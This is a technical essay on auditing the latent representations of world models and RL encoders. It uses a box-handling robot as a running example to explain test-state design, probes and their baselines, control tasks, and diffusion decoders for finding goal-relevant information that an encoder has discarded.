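In the counterexample for inverse information, the agent must take action a₀ in state s₀ and action a₁ in state s₁ to reach a reward. Suppose the encoder merges s₀ and s₁. The latent states before and after each step still identify the action, so the objective stays at its maximum, but the return is again half the optimum. Training the encoder to also predict the immediate reward doesn't help if s₀ and s₁ have the same immediate reward, as open and sealed boxes in the gripper do.

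Rakelly and colleagues then tested trained networks on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions with random actions, trained an encoder on each objective, froze it, and trained an agent on its latent states. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, and the encoder trained on inverse information captured the fruit poorly. A decoder made large errors recovering the fruit's position from the latent state, and the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower score. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. Because a single action sets the gripper, its current state doesn't help predict its next one unless the action is known. The encoder trained on state-only information captured the gripper's state at about chance level, so the agent could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper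 at random. The encoder trained on forward information worked in both games.

An insufficient objective allows an encoder to merge states but doesn't require it to. An encoder that keeps everything maximises all three objectives, and Rakelly and colleagues had to add a penalty on retained information to stop the inverse objective from producing such an encoder. The state-only encoder lost information about the gripper without any penalty. Average errors can also fail to reveal lost information. When the researchers trained agents to match the optimal action values directly, the errors were about the same for sufficient and insufficient representations, yet the resulting policies performed very differently. They suggest that small errors in a few states were enough to change the behaviour, which is a good reason to choose test states deliberately.

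The result for forward information does not extend to every model that predicts the next latent state. Many world models minimise a squared prediction error, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, show that this error can be zero even when the encoder merges distinct outcomes. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂, taken from the same state with probabilities p and 1−p, lead to visibly different outcomes with the same latent state. A predictor that always outputs this latent state makes no error. By contrast, any network that tries to infer the action from the two latent states has a mean squared error of at least

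p(1−p)‖a₁ − a₂‖² / d

where d is the number of action coordinates. For equally likely actions of −1 and +1, the bound is 1. It has the same form as the unavoidable error of a merged pair, with actions in place of rewards.

The two theorems are compatible because forward information includes the entropy of the next latent state, H(Zₜ₊₁), which shrinks when outcomes merge, while squared prediction error has no such term. Developers usually add a regulariser that spreads the latent states out, but differences in the background can provide that spread just as well as differences in outcomes can.

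Shi and colleagues also trained world models for Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal, using the same trajectories drawn in 24 appearances. Training with inverse prediction as well raised planning success from 9.1% to 77.2%. With a single appearance, it raised success only from 72.2% to 87.5%. When they shuffled the action labels, success fell to 9.4%, so the gain depended on correct labels. They did not measure whether the trained encoders merged outcomes, so the results are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm that merging caused the failures.

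*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) compares several objectives on one encoder architecture. The images were 12 by 12 pixels, with a small corner patch that was either on or off. Pendharkar varied whether the agent's actions controlled the patch and whether the patch determined which action was rewarded, then used a linear probe to predict from the latent state whether the patch was on. A score of 0.50 is chance.

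| Training objective | Controlled, relevant | Controlled, irrelevant | Uncontrolled, irrelevant | Uncontrolled, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forward prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Forward prediction given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse prediction, mostly optimal actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Forward prediction plus reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

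The uncontrolled patch changed at random, so encoding it didn't help forward prediction. Enlarging the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Rakelly and colleagues had noted that even forward information can fail when the reward depends on both the action and a random feature of this kind. The encoder also dropped the controlled patch, which is more surprising because the action determined how that patch changed, so a predictor that received the action could have forecast it. The theorem of Shi and colleagues allows this loss.

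With random actions, the accuracy of inverse prediction on the uncontrolled, relevant patch fell from 1.00 to 0.52, so an auditor needs to know which policy collected the data. But informative actions aren't always enough to preserve a relevant feature. When Rakelly and colleagues repeated the fruit game with data from an optimal policy, the inverse encoder could still lose the fruit. This is probably because the paddle's movement already reveals the action, whereas in Pendharkar's images only the uncontrolled patch revealed it.

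Adding the reward to forward prediction preserved exactly the relevant patches, and reward labels on 5% of the transitions were enough for perfect accuracy. Because these images are tiny and artificial, the table is more useful for deciding which tests to run first than for predicting their results. If a representation was trained by forward prediction without rewards, an auditor should first test features that change unpredictably. For inverse prediction, the first features to test are those outside the agent's control, and for reward-based training, those the training reward ignored. None of the objectives in the table preserves a feature that never varied.

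### Why training frames cannot test the lid

If every box in the training frames is sealed, two encoders can give identical latent states for all of those frames and still differ on an open box. One may map the open box to the same latent state as a sealed box, while the other maps it to a different one. Any measurement made only on training frames, such as a probe, a reconstruction or a distance, gives the same result for both encoders, and more frames of sealed boxes would not change that. Held-out frames from the same warehouse don't help either if every box in them is sealed.

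### Building the test states

The basic test compares a matched pair of states that show the same box in the same position under the same light, once with the flap open and once with it closed. The raised flap's shadow counts as part of the difference, but the camera must not move. Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated their agents on a larger matched set of 122 maze levels, which had the same walls and starting position and differed only in where the cheese was. If the encoder reads a history of observations, the whole history has to match except for the flap, and the auditor should replay the same actions in both versions.

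Even in a test set built from matched pairs, the goal feature can correlate with another feature. Suppose 90% of the open boxes are brown and 90% of the sealed ones are white. A probe that reads only the colour is right 90% of the time, even if the encoder has kept no information about the lid. Using equal numbers of open brown, open white, sealed brown and sealed white boxes makes the two features vary independently. The proxy also needs to vary independently of the goal feature. In CoinRun, this means including all four combinations of levels with or without a coin at the right-hand end and with or without one elsewhere. For the box robot, it means including open and sealed boxes both on and off the shelf.

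A probe may also infer the feature indirectly, from other information the encoder holds. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) discusses a network trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had recovered the board from the network's internal state, but this may not show that it had learned a general model of the game. The legal moves determine most of the board, so the network may have kept only what it needed to predict them. The same problem would arise for the box robot if open boxes bulged and needed a wider grip. A probe could then infer from the grip width whether a box was open, and it would fail on an open box that didn't bulge. The test set should therefore include open and sealed boxes of equal width.

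The auditor also needs nuisance-only pairs, which differ in something the intended reward ignores, such as the lighting or the wall behind the shelf. They show how much the latent state changes for reasons that don't matter. Without them, a small change in latent state between an open and a sealed box is hard to interpret. Freed and colleagues generated ten trajectories of a simulated arm and drew each over ten background videos. The 100 combinations let them compare a change of task state with a change of background. Before using a feature such as box colour as a nuisance, the auditor should check that the intended reward ignores it, which may not be true if red boxes contain chemicals.

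Half the boxes in the test set can be open even if only 10% will be open in deployment. In a set of 1,000 frames, this gives 500 open boxes rather than about 100, so the auditor can estimate errors on them more precisely. The auditor then has to reweight the results to match the deployment mix when estimating the unavoidable error in deployment. If the representation completely merges open and closed boxes, this error is 0.25 in the balanced set but 0.09 in deployment.

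The auditor must fit and test a probe on separate frames, and should split them by box and recording session. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies in both sets. For a similar reason, both halves of a matched pair belong in the same set. An auditor who tries several probes and keeps the best needs a third set for the final score. Reserving one kind of open box entirely for testing, such as boxes with torn flaps, would also help show whether the probe learned more than one way for a flap to stand up.

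### Simulators, staged scenes and generated images

A simulator gives the closest match, because the auditor can change one variable without changing the others. It can also produce thousands of pairs, as well as states that would be dangerous to stage physically. But the simulated flap may cast no shadow or pass through the gripper, and an encoder trained on photographs may respond oddly to rendered images of any box. Some editing tools also redraw the random background whenever they reload a scene. To catch this, the auditor can reload a scene without changing the lid and check that the image stays the same.

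Staged scenes come closest to deployment because they use the robot's own camera on real boxes, but more than the flap can change between pictures. Whoever opens the flap may nudge the box, and if all the sealed boxes are photographed first, the daylight may have changed by the time the open ones are. Alternating sealed and open boxes helps with the lighting. It also helps to photograph a box before and after removing and replacing it without touching its flap, because the two pictures show how much handling alone changes the latent state. Staging is slow, though, and few designers will stage hazardous states such as a chemical spill.

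An image generator can add an open flap to a photograph of a box, but it may also alter the texture of the whole picture or leave a faint seam around the edit. If only the open boxes come from the generator, a probe can score perfectly by detecting edited images, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the encoder recorded whether the flap was open. The auditor should therefore open some flaps, close others, and pass the unchanged pictures through the generator as well. The opposite error occurs when the generated flap is too blurred to recognise, because the encoder then appears to have discarded a distinction that the picture never showed. The auditor can detect this problem by computing a recovery reference on the same images.

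The robot's own world model is a poor choice of generator because its training data contained only closed lids, so it may well produce a sealed box when asked for an open one. Even with a better generator, a small set of staged photographs is worth the effort. If a probe separates open boxes from sealed ones in generated images but fails on the photographs, it has probably learned an artefact of the generated images.

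## Probing the latent state for goal-relevant features

The auditor can pass each test frame through the encoder and train a probe to predict a label, such as "open" or "sealed", from the latent state. If the probe does well on boxes that were not in its training data, the latent state must retain information about the label, because the probe has no other input.

### From frozen encoder to score

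The auditor first freezes the encoder, so that training adjusts only the probe's weights. Otherwise, the encoder might learn to record the lid during the test, and the score would no longer apply to the encoder in the robot. The encoder should also run exactly as it does in deployment. During training, some networks rescale each image's features using averages over the whole batch. If the auditor leaves this setting on, each box's latent state depends partly on the other boxes in the batch.

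The probe should take as input the vector that the planner, policy or reward model receives. An earlier layer of the encoder may still record the lid, but a planner that receives only the output can't use that information. Probing earlier layers can also show where a loss occurs. If a probe succeeds on the third layer and fails on the output, the layers in between have removed the information about the lid or made it harder to read.

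Every frame then needs a label, which can come from a simulator's variables or from a person. The person should inspect the box itself, because someone labelling from the pictures would miss any open lid that isn't visible in them. If 3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect probe will score only 97% accuracy against them.

Robotics researchers split their frames by episode, just as the auditor splits frames by box and recording session. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), for example, kept all frames from an episode together when probing for whether a robot was holding an object. A stricter split holds out whole tasks. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies that take images and written instructions, uses both splits and treats its results on unseen tasks separately.

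The auditor fits two probes to the same frames. One is linear, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the latent state's coordinates, often with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). The other is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. It helps to rescale the coordinates first. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that giving all coordinates equal variance and removing the correlations between them made linear probes rely less on misleading features, without requiring knowledge of what those features were. However, this rescaling also enlarges very small differences between latent states, so a probe may succeed by using differences too small for the planner to use.

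Next, the auditor tests the probe on data where the proxy no longer predicts the feature. Suppose grip width correctly indicated the lid for 90% of the open boxes and 90% of the sealed ones used for fitting. A probe that relies only on width drops to 50% accuracy when width and lid vary independently, and to 10% when the auditor reverses the pairing. A probe that detects the lid itself keeps about the same accuracy throughout.

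This test is necessary because high accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary linear probes with probes deliberately trained on features that merely accompany a concept, and concludes that accurate probes often rely heavily on such features. Weak correlations may do little harm. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes identified known concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. The correlation between width and lid in the example is higher, at 0.8, if half the boxes are open.

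### The base-rate trap

If 10% of the test boxes are open, a probe that always predicts "sealed" is 90% accurate. A probe that can usually tell open boxes from sealed ones may score lower. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 boxes, it correctly classifies 80 of the 100 open boxes but misclassifies 90 of the 900 sealed ones. Including the 20 open boxes it misses, it makes 110 mistakes, so its accuracy is 89%.

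Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on open and on sealed boxes, correctly ranks the informative probe (85%) above the constant one (50%). Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen open box a higher "open" score than a randomly chosen sealed one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering, whatever the share of open boxes. Neither measure shows how often a probe is right when it calls a box open. The informative probe calls 170 boxes open, but only 80 of them (47%) are.

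For numerical targets, researchers usually report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the target's variance. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. On new data, R² can be negative if the probe does worse than predicting the average. The intended reward of the boxes has a variance of 0.09, so a probe with an R² of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.045, and the unavoidable error is at most that large.

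Training on equal numbers of open and sealed boxes stops the probe from always predicting "sealed", but it can make that bound unnecessarily loose. If the latent state contains no information about the lid, the probe learns to predict a reward of 0.5 for every box, and its error stays at 0.25 even after the auditor reweights the test results to match the deployment mix. The auditor therefore has to reweight the training data too, giving each open box a weight of 0.2 and each sealed box a weight of 1.8.

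### Raw observations, random encoders and shuffled labels

A score is hard to interpret on its own, so the auditor compares it with three baselines. The first is the recovery reference, which is the score of a network that reads the raw pictures. If that network also fails, the camera may not show the lid, or there may be too few frames to learn from.

The second baseline is a probe on a random encoder, which has the same architecture as the audited one but untrained weights. Random networks often preserve much of their input, so this probe may do well. Even then, if a probe on the audited encoder can read the lid on new boxes, the encoder has kept that information, whether or not training was the cause. The comparison is more useful when the audited encoder scores lower than the random one, because this means training has made the lid harder to read.

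For the third baseline, the auditor shuffles the labels and fits the probe again, which should produce a score no better than chance. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. For the box robot, the auditor should shuffle the labels between boxes, not between individual frames. All the frames of a box then share the same shuffled label, so if some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can beat chance, which reveals the mistake.

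In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied these baselines to two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory, then fitted a ridge probe and a small neural network to predict them at every layer, using 10,000 frames per game.

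In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, both linear and nonlinear probes located the paddle almost perfectly. For the ball's horizontal position, the best linear probe on IRIS had an R² of 0.85 and the best nonlinear probe 0.91. Both did worse on the vertical position, at 0.58 and 0.59. For the horizontal position, R² was −1.21 with a random model and −0.51 with shuffled labels, so the results for the trained model are not due to the probes alone.

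The comparison with raw pixels is less reliable. A linear probe on the pixels located the paddle almost perfectly but had an R² of −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position, even though the ball is visible on the screen. The probe may have overfitted, because a 64 by 64 colour frame contains 12,288 numbers and each round of fitting used 8,000 frames. Zhang concludes that the world models extract structure that is not trivial to get from the pixels. That is reasonable if it refers to how easily a linear probe can read the ball's position, but the low score doesn't mean the pixels lack that information. For an audit, the recovery reference should be the best predictor the auditor can train, such as an image network.

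The results also depended on the layer and the type of probe. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, R² for the ball's horizontal position was −0.27 with the linear probe and 0.91 with the nonlinear one. An auditor who used only linear probes at that layer would have concluded that the model had discarded the ball's horizontal position.

Zhang also tested whether the models use the positions. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the latent space, and Zhang pushed IRIS's internal state along it by increasing amounts. The larger the push, the more the model's predictions changed, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representation. However, pushing a network's state further in almost any direction is likely to change its output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure of change also doesn't show whether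 the predicted ball moved the way it should. A more convincing test would be to push the state towards "ball further left" and check whether the ball is further left in the next predicted frame.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may succeed by memorising examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, produced for it. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags follow no rule, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag.

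Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task could therefore be due to its greater capacity to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on parts of speech fell only to 97.2%, while its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

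Selectivity can also separate encoders on which probes reach nearly equal accuracy. A linear probe got 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 for the ELMo layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang infer from the difference in selectivity that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

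Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task, even though the paper's other tests had indicated that this method learned the least on its own. A representation that makes individual words easy to identify also makes random tags easier to learn, so control accuracy depends partly on the representation.

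For the box robot, a direct copy of this control task would be useless. The auditor would give each box a random label, but the training and test sets have no boxes in common, so memorising the training labels wouldn't help on the test set. Every probe would score at chance on the control task and look perfectly selective. Splitting the data by box rules out this kind of memorisation, but a probe can still exploit anything the two sets share, such as positions on the shelf.

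*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a problem of this kind. The researchers probed a language model's internal states for whether they would lead to a correct answer, which depended on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. For the box robot, the second control would shuffle "open" and "sealed" among boxes in the same place on the shelf. A probe that reads only the place does equally well on the real and shuffled labels, because shuffling doesn't change the share of open boxes in each place. Any advantage on the real labels comes from something else in the latent state.

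### The dispute over probe capacity

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a label. Any probe's expected loss gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. In their view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

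Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their argument. A language model almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different vector, so researchers know before training any probe that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, though they don't propose a measure.

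Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show that even a strong probe can miss information. They compared vectors from BERT, a language model that uses the whole sentence, with vectors that depend only on the word. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, since they also identify the word. But in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower, even though they trained 50 probes for each setting and kept the best.

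Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own control, which compares a representation with a simplified version of itself. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that this method and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and that in practice the two largely agree on which probes to select. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A complicated probe takes more bits to describe, so this measure reflects both how well the probe predicts and how much effort that takes.

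For an audit, each side is right about a different question. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best available probe is right if the auditor wants to know whether the latent state encodes the lid at all, provided the test boxes are new and the proxy varies independently of the lid.

A probe that tests whether the robot's reward model could use the lid should have the same architecture as that model and train on about as many open boxes as the designers could supply when they retrain it. If a powerful probe needs 50,000 examples of open boxes and the designers can collect only 200, its success is little evidence that the reward model could learn to use the lid. Selectivity is more relevant here, because a probe that has to memorise individual boxes will fail on new ones.

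### PokeWorld

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) probes world models using PokeWorld, a two-dimensional simulation the team built in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness change between episodes but its appearance doesn't, so these properties show only in its motion and the contact force. An object with more drag slows down faster when it glides, and a heavier one gains less speed from the same push. Stiffness mainly changes the height and duration of the force peak when the finger hits the object, and has little effect on the motion that follows.

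The robot records small greyscale frames, the finger's own position and velocity, and touch readings. To measure how well these observations reveal each property, Tan and colleagues trained a recurrent network on windows of 16 time steps. They use its R² on new episodes as the reference for recovery. They then trained world models on 4,000 episodes to predict future latent states. The models differed in whether they also received the motion and touch readings, and in whether they had to predict them. After freezing each model, they fitted ridge probes on 1,600 other episodes and tested them on another 800.

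The table gives the average R² over three training runs for windows in which the finger touched the object. The recovery reference uses the frames, motion, touch and actions.

| World model receives | Also predicts | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Nothing else | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Frames, motion, touch | Nothing else | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Frames | Motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
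| Frames | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Frames | Motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Frames, motion, touch | Motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The second row shows that an encoder can discard information it receives. This model had the full touch readings, from which the reference network recovered stiffness at 0.78, but the probe on the model's latent state did no better than guessing the average. When the model also had to predict touch, the score rose to 0.50. Tan and colleagues explain that knowing a property reduces squared prediction error only if the property changes the expected value of what the model predicts. Stiffness hardly affects later frames but does affect the touch peak. When they gradually removed the moments of contact from the touch-prediction loss, stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.00.

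The fourth row shows that a latent state can score higher than the recovery reference. This model received only frames, and its latent state gave an R² of 0.43 for stiffness, but the reference network got −0.03 when Tan and colleagues limited it to frames and actions. They had summarised the frames as the object's trajectory, which leaves out the finger and may have removed useful evidence. The world model also had touch readings to learn from during training. An auditor who trusted the reference would have wrongly concluded that the frames contained no information about stiffness.

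Small neural networks, which are more flexible probes than ridge regression, didn't find more. Their R² for mass was 0.00 on the first two models, compared with 0.13 and 0.21 for ridge regression, and their R² for drag on the last model was 0.05, compared with 0.12. The networks could in principle have matched the linear probe, but with limited data they didn't. An auditor who runs only a nonlinear probe can therefore miss information that a linear one would find.

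For drag, the probe on the model that received and predicted everything had an R² of 0.12 on contact windows, against a reference of 0.41. But drag is hard to detect while the finger is pushing. On windows where the object glided freely, the reference rose to 0.99, and the probe also did far better, though still well below the reference.

Tan and colleagues then checked whether the model's forecasts depended on drag. They divided the change in predicted distance due to drag by the change in true distance. A ratio of 1 means the forecast responds to drag as strongly as the real motion does, and 0 means it ignores drag. For glides, the ratio was 1.04, although the predicted distances were generally too short. The forecasts come only from the latent state and the planned actions, so the latent state must contain information about drag that the linear probe extracted poorly. Perhaps it encodes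 something like how far the object will travel. Recovering drag would then require comparing that distance with the current speed, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum.

The researchers trained another model with extra targets chosen to make the three properties easy to read, and gave it the object's position and velocity. A linear probe read drag from this model's latent state almost perfectly on the same glides, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

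For mass, Tan and colleagues also tested whether a new reader could fix the forecasts. They froze two world models, one trained with the extra targets and one without, and trained new networks on each to predict how a push would move the object. When they trained these networks directly on the effect of the push, the prediction error was 0.19 for both, on a scale where predicting no effect scores 1. But the predictions responded to mass at 0.60 of the true rate with the first world model and only 0.06 with the second. A new reader could therefore use information about mass from the first model but mostly not from the second, a difference that the prediction error alone would not have revealed.

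Because PokeWorld is small, with three hidden properties and world models of about five million parameters, Tan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on recordings of real robots. They probed an untrained encoder that took images, arm position and force as input, and the probe predicted the current force with an R² of 0.91 on unseen tasks. After the same architecture was trained to predict only future latent states, R² fell to −0.16, so training had made force unreadable to the probe. When the prediction targets also included force and position, R² was 0.88. On a second robot, the encoder trained to predict force scored 0.87 on new episodes of familiar tasks but 0.56 on unseen tasks, so the choice of split can change the result considerably.

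### What success and failure establish

If a probe succeeds on new boxes when the proxy is controlled for, that kind of probe can detect from the latent state whether a box is open or sealed, in the kinds of states tested. The result doesn't extend to boxes with torn flaps if the test had none. It also doesn't show that the planner uses the information about the lid, or that open and sealed boxes are far apart in the latent space.

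Probe scores can be a poor guide to how well an agent performs. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several world models on Push-T, a block-pushing task. For every model except one whose latent states had collapsed, linear probes for the state had an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, and scores for action probes varied just as little. But success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

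A model can also perform well when probes can't read a feature from its state. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained world models for a robot that moves a cube to a target position. Their own model had the highest planning success, at 79.27%, and a linear probe's predictions of the cube's position correlated with the true values at 0.983. For the cube's rotation about the vertical axis, the correlation was only 0.241, and a nonlinear probe did no better. The goal specifies only a position, so the planner could succeed without the rotation. If the designers later wanted the cube's label to face forwards, this encoder might not support that goal.

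A probe can fail for several reasons, and the baselines help narrow them down. For the cube, a nonlinear probe on a competing world model, PLDM, predicted the same rotation with a correlation of 0.904. The camera images therefore contain enough information to predict the rotation, and the problem is in the encoder or the probe. If no predictor can recover a feature even from the raw observations, the cause may be the observations, the labels or the amount of data. To check the amount of data, the auditor can double the number of frames. If the probe's score rises, it needed more data.

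When the recovery reference succeeds and every probe fails despite plenty of data, the encoder has probably discarded the feature or stored it in a form that an ordinary downstream model wouldn't learn to use. Both cases have much the same consequences for a robot that relies on such a model. But probe failures can't prove that the information is gone, because a probe's error is only an upper bound on the unavoidable error. Proof requires finding pairs of states that differ in the feature but have the same encoding.

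### Probing for the intended reward

The most direct probe predicts the intended reward. Researchers use similar reward probes to compare encoders. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a single linear layer to predict the reward observed in each state. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) predicts only whether a reward occurs. Both use rewards recorded during play. The box robot's recorded rewards would be useless as labels because the training reward was 1 for every shelved box, including open ones. The auditor has to label the test states, including those with open boxes, with the intended reward.

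The probe can also take the proposed action as input, as one of the reward probes in *Decision-Metric Alignment* does. For a box in the gripper, the label is again the intended reward for shelving it.

A reward probe has two advantages over probing a list of separate features. Its error directly gives an upper bound on the unavoidable error. It can also respond to features that nobody listed, as long as the people who score the test states judge each state as a whole. If they give a soaked box a reward of 0, the probe has to detect damp cardboard to predict the score, even if "wet" was not on the list.

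However, a good overall score can hide the loss of a feature. Suppose half the test states have a box on the shelf, 10% of those boxes are open, and the reward is 1 only for a sealed box on the shelf. A probe that detects the box but not whether it is open has a mean squared error of 0.045. The variance of the reward is 0.2475, so R² is 0.82. The auditor should therefore also compare predictions for pairs of states that differ only in whether the flap of the box on the shelf is open. The predicted reward should be about 1 lower when the flap is open, but this probe predicts the same reward for both. Simple baselines also help. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* includes separate predictors based on task progress and time remaining, since a probe might predict a value from how far the robot has got.

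A poor linear probe score doesn't mean a feature is missing, either. Suppose the latent state has one coordinate for whether the box is on the shelf and another for whether it is sealed, and the two vary independently, with each true half the time. Linear probes can recover both features perfectly. But the reward is 1 only when both are true, and the best weighted sum of the two coordinates predicts it with an R² of 0.67. A small nonlinear probe can combine them and predict the reward exactly.

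## Reconstructing observations from the latent state

A probe tests one label at a time, so someone has to think of the label first. A decoder reverses the encoder, taking a latent state and producing an observation that could have led to it. If the auditor gives it the latent state of an open box and the picture shows a sealed one, the encoder may have discarded whether the box is open. The picture might also lack the box's hazard sticker, which nobody had thought to test for. But the decoder is also a trained network, and its mistakes can look like information the encoder discarded.

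### One average image or many possible ones

A deterministic decoder returns a single image for each latent state. Training usually minimises the squared pixel difference between this image and the original picture, so the best output is the average of all the pictures that share the latent state. Suppose the encoder gives open and closed boxes the same latent state, and 10% of the boxes are open. The average then shows a closed box with an open flap at a tenth of its normal contrast, which an auditor could easily overlook.

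A decoder that predicts an average blurs any detail the latent state doesn't determine. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares two decoders paired with the same encoder architecture, and the one that predicts an average for each pixel tends to produce blurrier images. Other training methods can make a deterministic decoder's image sharp, but that image shows only one possibility and doesn't indicate what the others are.

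A stochastic decoder takes random numbers as well as the latent state, and returns a different image each time the numbers change. Ideally, each kind of image appears as often as it does among the real pictures with that latent state. If the representation has fully merged open and sealed lids, about 10 images in 100 would show a clearly open lid and the other 90 a sealed one.

### RCDM

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built a stochastic decoder called the representation-conditioned diffusion model, or RCDM. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. The method has five steps:

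1. Freeze the encoder and compute the latent state of every training image.
2. Add varying amounts of noise to the images, and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy image and the latent state of the clean one.
3. Take a new image, compute its latent state, and generate several images from it, each from different starting noise.
4. Encode the generated images and check that their latent states are close to the original one.
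5. Compare the generated images. Aspects they share count as retained by the encoder, and aspects that vary count as discarded.

For the fourth step, Bordes and colleagues ranked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by how close their latent states were to that of each generated image. They then looked up the rank of the photograph they had started from. The mean rank was 1.00 for two encoders trained without labels (DINO and Barlow Twins), 1.01 for a third (SwAV) and 1.16 for a fourth (SimCLR). It was 5.65 for an encoder trained to predict class labels. Bordes and colleagues suggest that training on labels pulls images of the same class together, so a small error can change which photograph is nearest.

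A rank of 1 only means that no other photograph in the set was closer. For the box robot, the auditor should therefore add the sealed partner of each open box to the comparison set. Otherwise, a picture with the wrong lid could still get a perfect rank because every other photograph shows a different box.

Ranks also don't show how far the generated images are from the target latent states. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) measured these distances for 200 photographs, using an encoder trained on class labels. The mean squared distance from the target was 277 for RCDM's images, compared with 70.7 for the nearest other real photograph. This is a hard test for RCDM, because this type of encoder has the worst ranks and half of the photographs came from a dataset that RCDM had not trained on. Still, many of RCDM's images looked plausible,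 so judging an image by eye can't replace re-encoding it.

Shirahama and colleagues' own decoder needs no training. At each step, it encodes the image an existing diffusion model is producing and adjusts the next step to bring the result closer to the target. This reduced the mean squared distance to 8.6, but each image took about two and a half hours on one graphics card, so 100 would take about ten days. The method keeps the closest image from each run, so it is better suited to finding a match than to estimating how often a feature appears.

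### What the training objective removed

The four encoders trained without labels had learned to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and recoloured versions. Their training objectives applied to the output of the projector, a small network on top of the main network, the backbone. Users normally keep only the backbone after training.

Bordes and colleagues generated images from the backbone's output and from the projector's output. Those from the backbone varied little, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same, while those from the projector varied much more. Bordes and colleagues then altered a photograph and checked whether the generated images changed with it. The backbone had retained the object's scale, the background colours and whether the photograph was in colour, although training had encouraged the network to ignore such changes.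 Most of the invariance to these changes appeared only in the projector.

Bordes and colleagues trained a separate RCDM for each output, so some of the difference could come from the decoders. But linear probes for the image class were also about 10 percentage points more accurate on the backbone. An auditor therefore can't reliably infer what an earlier layer has kept from the training objective.

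### Later uses

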